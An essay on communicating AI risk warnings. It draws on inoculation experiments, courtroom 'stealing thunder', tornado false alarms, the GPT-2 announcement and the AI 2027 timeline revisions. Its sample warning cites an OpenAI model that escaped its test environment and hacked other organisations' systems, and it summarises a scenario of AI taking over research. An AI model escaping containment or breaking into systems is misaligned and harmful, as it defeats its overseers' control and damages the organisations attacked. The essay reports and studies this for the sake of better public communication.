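Lumsdaine and Janis ran the classic experiment on delayed effects shortly before the Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949. They published it as *Resistance to "Counterpropaganda" Produced by One-Sided and Two-Sided "Propaganda" Presentations* (1953). American high school students heard a recorded radio programme arguing that the Soviet Union could not make large numbers of atomic bombs for at least five years. One version gave only the supporting reasons, while the other also discussed reasons to expect the bombs sooner. A week later, half of each group heard a second programme arguing the opposite.

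The table gives the net share of students who moved towards the first programme's conclusion:

| First programme | Heard no opposing programme | Heard the opposing programme |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 64% | 2% |
| Two-sided | 69% | 61% |

The second, opposing programme removed nearly all the effect of the one-sided version but little of the effect of the two-sided one. Without that programme, the two versions would have seemed about equally effective.

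The topic is close to that of an AI warning, since it was a forecast of how soon someone would have a dangerous technology, but this forecast was meant to reassure. The two-sided programme had made students hold on to that reassuring view, and within months the Soviet test cast doubt on it.

### How inoculation works

William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis proposed an explanation in 1961. People rarely hear objections to a belief that everyone around them shares, so they are confident in it but have no practice defending it. Hearing a weakened objection along with its answer gives them that practice, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

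Suppose a woman thinks that people could lose control of AI, and a critic will soon tell her that chatbots cannot even get simple facts right. A speaker could prepare her like this:

> Chatbots often get simple facts wrong, and people will tell you that this is a reason not to fear them. But a system that gets facts wrong can still be good at breaking into computers. This year an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other organisations' systems.

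The first sentence warns her that an attack is coming, which gives her a reason to think about her defence. The second grants the factual part of the objection. The last two weaken the objection by explaining why the critic's conclusion doesn't follow.

A week later the critic arrives with evidence, perhaps a BBC-led study quoted in Stafford's *Helping people spot misinformation*. The study found that 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news had at least one significant problem, and 20% had major accuracy problems. The woman can now reply that a system doesn't need to summarise the news well to be dangerous. Someone who heard only the one-sided warning would have to work out that reply alone.

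A concession that the speaker leaves unanswered makes the listener less prepared for a later attack. She has already heard the speaker accept the objection at full strength, and the critic can now add figures and quote the speaker in support. Knowing that an attack is coming may help a little. Josh Compton and Bobi Ivanov (2012) found that people who received only a warning resisted an attack better than people who received none. But a speaker who says "today's systems still invent facts" and moves on hasn't warned the listener that an attack is coming.

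If the speaker replies that "limits like these have been receding quickly", the critic can dispute the trend by citing the BBC study, which found some improvement but still many errors. The reply about hacking would hold even if chatbots never got better at facts. The size of the admission also matters, because if the speaker had said that chatbots "occasionally" make mistakes, the 45% figure would make her seem to have played them down.

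### How much protection a reply gives

Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated McGuire and Papageorgis's experiment with 679 students in the Netherlands. The beliefs were that antibiotics have been of great importance to mankind and that it is important to invest in education. Some students read essays that raised objections to these beliefs and refuted them. Others read essays with only supporting arguments, and a third group read nothing. Between two and seven days later, everyone read a strong attack on both beliefs. These were the average ratings, where 15 means "definitely true":

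| What students read first | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Objections with replies | 12.91 | 11.51 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.38 | 10.97 |
| Nothing | 13.13 | 10.91 |

Belief fell by 1.4 points among students who had read the replies, and by 2.4 among those who had read only supporting arguments. The second group did no better than students who had read nothing.

That one-point advantage overstates the benefit of inoculation, because nearly half of it comes from the inoculated students' lower starting point. A speaker would care more about where people ended up, and the inoculated students finished 0.54 points ahead of those who had read supporting arguments (about d = 0.27).

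Even that figure may be too high. Fransen and colleagues continued only with students who rated both beliefs at 10 or more before the attack, which removed 188 people. If reading the objections had made some students seriously doubt the beliefs, this cutoff would have excluded the students for whom inoculation had backfired.

In a separate experiment with 168 students, McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested whether replies also protect people against objections they haven't heard. The beliefs were about health, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. Again, 15 is the strongest belief:

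| What students read first | No attack | Attack with the objections already answered | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 | – | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | 13.48 | – | 10.54 |
| Objections with replies only | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Replies alone worked well against the objections they answered but gave no protection against new ones. Students who also read supporting arguments resisted both kinds of objection fairly well. The warning with a concession and a reply most resembles this combination, because it both argues that the danger exists and answers an objection.

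The one-sided text did best when no attack followed and poorly when one did. So the better choice depends on how likely the attack is. Compared with the one-sided text, the combination left belief 0.86 points lower without an attack and 0.97 points higher after an attack that used the answered objections. The two texts would do equally well on average if the probability of that attack were:

0.86 / (0.86 + 0.97) ≈ 0.47

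The same calculation for the Dutch experiment also gives about 47%. These figures are rough. Some of McGuire's groups had only 24 students, the combination was twice as long as the other texts, and the gap of 0.86 could be due to chance. Still, anyone who hears a warning about AI will very likely hear about chatbots' mistakes afterwards, so it makes sense to answer that objection in advance, but there is much less reason to raise an obscure one.

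McGuire also gave some students the defence after the attack instead of before it, and it worked about as well. A debater who knows she will speak last can therefore wait to answer her critic, but a newspaper columnist usually can't, because many of her readers will never see her reply.

### Pooled results and a dispute

*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010) pooled the research. As quoted by Fransen and colleagues, it found that inoculation increased resistance by about d = 0.4 compared with no message and about d = 0.2 compared with supporting arguments. The second figure is more relevant to someone choosing between a one-sided warning and one that also answers objections, but only about half of the studies made that comparison. Banas and Rains found no significant difference in resistance between attacks that used the answered objections and attacks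 that used others, so McGuire's result on new objections may not be typical.

Most early inoculation experiments protected beliefs that nearly everyone held. Fear of losing control of AI isn't that widely shared, and a listener who doesn't have it has no belief to protect. Inoculation is therefore more useful for keeping people convinced than for convincing sceptics, although some researchers have begun to test it on people who don't yet hold the belief.

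Recent research mostly tests a different technique, "prebunking", which teaches people to recognise misinformation before they meet it. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* pooled 40 studies and found that prebunking made misleading content seem less credible (d = 0.35). But prebunking might do this just by making people suspicious of all content.

Researchers disagree about whether inoculating people against misinformation makes them more suspicious of news in general. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) analysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, and found that games and videos helped people tell reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*,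 a preprint covering 30 experiments, found that inoculation made people no better at telling true from false, but more inclined to call things false.

Stafford thinks the larger analysis makes it more likely that inoculation works, but leaves room for doubt. All 33 experiments came from the research group that did the analysis, so they could share a flaw, such as using fake news that is unrealistically easy to spot. He also points to an independent study which found that inoculation made people more sceptical without improving their judgement.

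The dispute matters for AI warnings because critics who say that chatbots get facts wrong are not spreading misinformation. A reply that explains why those mistakes are weak evidence that AI is safe helps listeners judge the critics' argument. If the reply only teaches listeners to distrust critics, they will also dismiss the ones who are right.

### How long it lasts

*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) measured how quickly protection fades. In the first study, 1,825 people read either an unrelated text or one that prepared them for false claims that scientists disagree about global warming. They then saw a misleading petition immediately, about 8 days later or about 29 days later. The preparatory text's effect on how much people thought scientists agreed fell from d = 0.74 to 0.38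 and then to 0.28.

Part of the immediate effect was ordinary persuasion. People who read the text and then the petition thought there was more scientific agreement than they had at the start, so the text must have done more than block the petition's effect. Some participants read the text again after about eight days. The effect among them was d = 0.48 at 29 days, though the difference between them and people who had read it once could be due to chance.

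A few results suggest longer protection. *Prebunking misinformation on social media* (2026) reports an Instagram trial in which people who had seen an inoculation advertisement were better at spotting emotional manipulation in an invented headline. The difference was still detectable five months later.

Maertens and colleagues found that the effect lasted longest in people who remembered the text best. This suggests that conceding a point can be risky, because listeners may forget the speaker's reply before they forget the concession. "Chatbots get facts wrong" is short, and each new mistake reminds listeners of it. A reply with a memorable example, such as the escaped model, may be remembered longer than a general remark about progress, but no experiment appears to have tested this with AI warnings.

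### Admitting a weakness before an opponent reveals it

Trial lawyers "steal thunder" by revealing damaging information about their own side before the other side does. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Kipling Williams, Martin Bourgeois and Robert Croyle tested this tactic on mock jurors. Some jurors heard the damaging information from the other side, some heard it first from the side it hurt, and some never heard it. The information did less damage when the side it hurt revealed it first.

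In *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003), Dolnik, Case and Williams examined why it helps a lawyer to disclose a damaging fact first. They found evidence that jurors reinterpreted the fact, perhaps reasoning that a lawyer would not volunteer anything very serious. But the tactic stopped working when the opposing lawyer told jurors that it had been used on them. A critic could do the same to someone warning about AI by saying, "She mentions AI's mistakes so that you'll trust her about the rest."

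That null result is a reason to choose admissions that would still look sensible after the critic had exposed the motive for them. This favors admissions that have a real answer over those made only to seem candid, because exposing the motive doesn't weaken the answer.

If jurors do take disclosure as a sign that a problem is minor, the effect of disclosure on worry about AI would depend on what the speaker discloses. A campaigner who mentions chatbots' mistakes before her critics do might make the mistakes seem less important, which would help her warning. An AI company that is first to announce that its model hacked somebody might make the hacking seem less important and leave the public calmer than the facts justify.

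### When the danger doesn't arrive

Warnings can also lose credibility when the predicted date passes and nothing happens. Weather forecasters have the most experience of this. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more Americans in places where more of the recent warnings had been false alarms. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths.

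People don't seem to keep an accurate count of false alarms, however. Joseph Trainor and colleagues, in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), also found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. But a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict its residents' estimates of it, so it is unclear how false alarms changed their behaviour.

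Other research has found little harm from false alarms. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes in 1996 prompted evacuation orders but came ashore in North Carolina. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), they reported that these false alarms had little influence on whether residents, who had seen how close the storms came, expected to leave next time. In a laboratory task about salting icy roads, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) found that modest reductions in false alarms made little difference to whether people followed advice, while adding the probability of frost improved their decisions.

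AI forecasters can't build a record as weather forecasters do. Tornado warnings come every year and people can check them within the hour, but if a warning of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to credit the forecaster. The public can therefore mostly check only smaller, earlier predictions and dates that have passed without the predicted catastrophe.

The more confident a forecaster was of disaster, the more a decade without one should count against her. Suppose she puts the chance of disaster this decade at 10%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and a listener thinks the two are equally likely to have the right figure. If nothing happens, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.99, so his confidence in her figure should fall only from 50% to about 48%. If she had said 90%, it should fall to about 9%. But a listener who remembers only that she "predicted disaster" will treat the 10% and 90%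 forecasts as equally wrong.

### GPT-2 and the loss of the caveats

That is roughly what happened to one of the best-known warnings in AI. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs. In *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as fake news, impersonation and spam.

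In the announcement, OpenAI conceded that GPT-2 repeated itself, changed subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water. It also called its decision to hold the model back an experiment and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

The *Guardian* wrote in its headline that day that the text generator "may be too dangerous to release". OpenAI released larger versions during the year and the full model on 5 November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics of later warnings have often cited GPT-2 as a false alarm, usually quoting the headline without the "may".

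The absence of misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated, that the model was too weak to be useful to criminals, or that the gradual release gave people time to prepare. OpenAI's concessions don't settle which explanation is right, but they do show that it never claimed to be certain. Readers will see this only if they look up the announcement, because a four-word summary leaves the concessions out.

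A single case can't show whether the concessions helped, because nobody knows how people would have remembered the announcement without them. But it suggests that people are unlikely to remember a caveat unless it is in the sentence they repeat. "We're delaying this for nine months to see whether people misuse it" would have been harder to portray as a failed prediction.

### Changing a forecast in public

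A forecaster can revise a predicted date before it passes. In *The Self-Presentational Consequences of Upholding One's Stance in Spite of the Evidence* (2019), Leslie John and colleagues studied how people react when someone changes their mind. In a competition for start-up companies, entrepreneurs seldom backed down when someone challenged their claims, but those who did impressed the judges more. In experiments, people saw backing down in the face of evidence as a sign of intelligence but also of low confidence.

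Revising a forecast can do more harm when the original sounded certain. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans for *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (2020). Playing down the uncertainty in Covid-19 projections could raise support at first, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Similarly, in the vaccine experiments, admitting uncertainty early protected trust when the evidence changed.

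*AI 2027* put both findings to a public test. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario on 3 April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research during 2027, with human extinction as one of two endings. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median estimates, the dates by which they put the odds at even, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's was 2028.

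By November 2025 he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". The authors added a note to the scenario explaining the difference between their most likely year and their medians. At the end of December their organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than their earlier model had. They said this was mainly because they expected a smaller boost from AI that automates only part of the research.

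Critics treated the revised forecast as an admission of failure. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, argued that forecasters who had moved from 2027 to 2030 within months should rename the project or make the change more prominent than a footnote. In January 2026 the *Guardian* ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". In a post titled *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters replied that news reports had made substantial errors. Supporters thought that honest forecasters ought to make such revisions.

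Both sides had a point. A change from 2028 to about 2030 is modest for such an uncertain forecast, and smaller than a reader of the title would think. But the authors chose a title with a single date in it, which helped make the scenario famous, and their caveats reached far fewer people than the date did.

The critics also judged the scenario early. As of December 2026, the year in its title has not begun, so nobody can yet say that its date has failed, only that its authors came to think it less likely. No survey appears to have measured whether the revision changed public trust in them. Most of the reactions came from people who already had strong views about AI, who can read the same revision as proof of honesty or of incompetence.

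### When the admission goes out of date

An outdated concession underestimates AI, the opposite error from a false alarm, and concessions about mathematics have become outdated quickly. FrontierMath is a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, and its hardest tier, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI. The model also solved the last remaining problem that no AI system had solved.

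In July 2025 a speaker might have made the seemingly fair and well-informed concession that "AI cannot do research-level mathematics." Within 14 months it was badly wrong. The wording "as of this month, the best systems fail at nearly all of these problems" would have given readers an equally accurate picture in July 2025 without leaving them with a false belief in September 2026.

If a speaker says "AI cannot do this" and AI later does it, she looks like someone who doesn't understand the technology, although nobody can accuse her of having exaggerated it. Her listeners may become more worried, since AI has done something that even she thought it couldn't do, but they may also trust her later claims less. The people who relied on her are harmed more than she is. A government that took "cannot" to mean "will not for years" would have lost 14 months in which to prepare.

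If she said "as of this month, the best systems fail at this", her statement remains correct even after systems improve. She can cite it as the start of a trend from about 5% then to 97.6% now. Unlike an undated concession, it then becomes evidence for her warning.

The dated wording has drawbacks too. It concedes less, because "as of this month" hints that the limit won't last, so a sceptic may give her less credit. She also has to keep checking that it is current. A talk she recorded in July 2025 would still be true in September 2026, but viewers would wonder why she was discussing such old results. She can usually speak only for public systems, because AI companies often have stronger unreleased models, so "the best public systems" is more accurate than "the best systems".

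Listing several limits makes it more likely that at least one concession will become false. If each of three limits independently has a 30% chance of being overcome within a year, the chance that all three still hold at the end of the year is 0.7³, or about 34%. A book that conceded those three limits and took a year to reach readers would more likely than not contain a false concession.

A speaker can reduce the risk by naming the test as well as the date. For example, the statement "In November 2026, none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its own staff" will remain true whatever later models can do. Listeners may still shorten it to "AI can't do office work", as headline writers shortened OpenAI's caution about GPT-2. But when a newer model passes the test, the speaker can show exactly what she said and how long the limit lasted.
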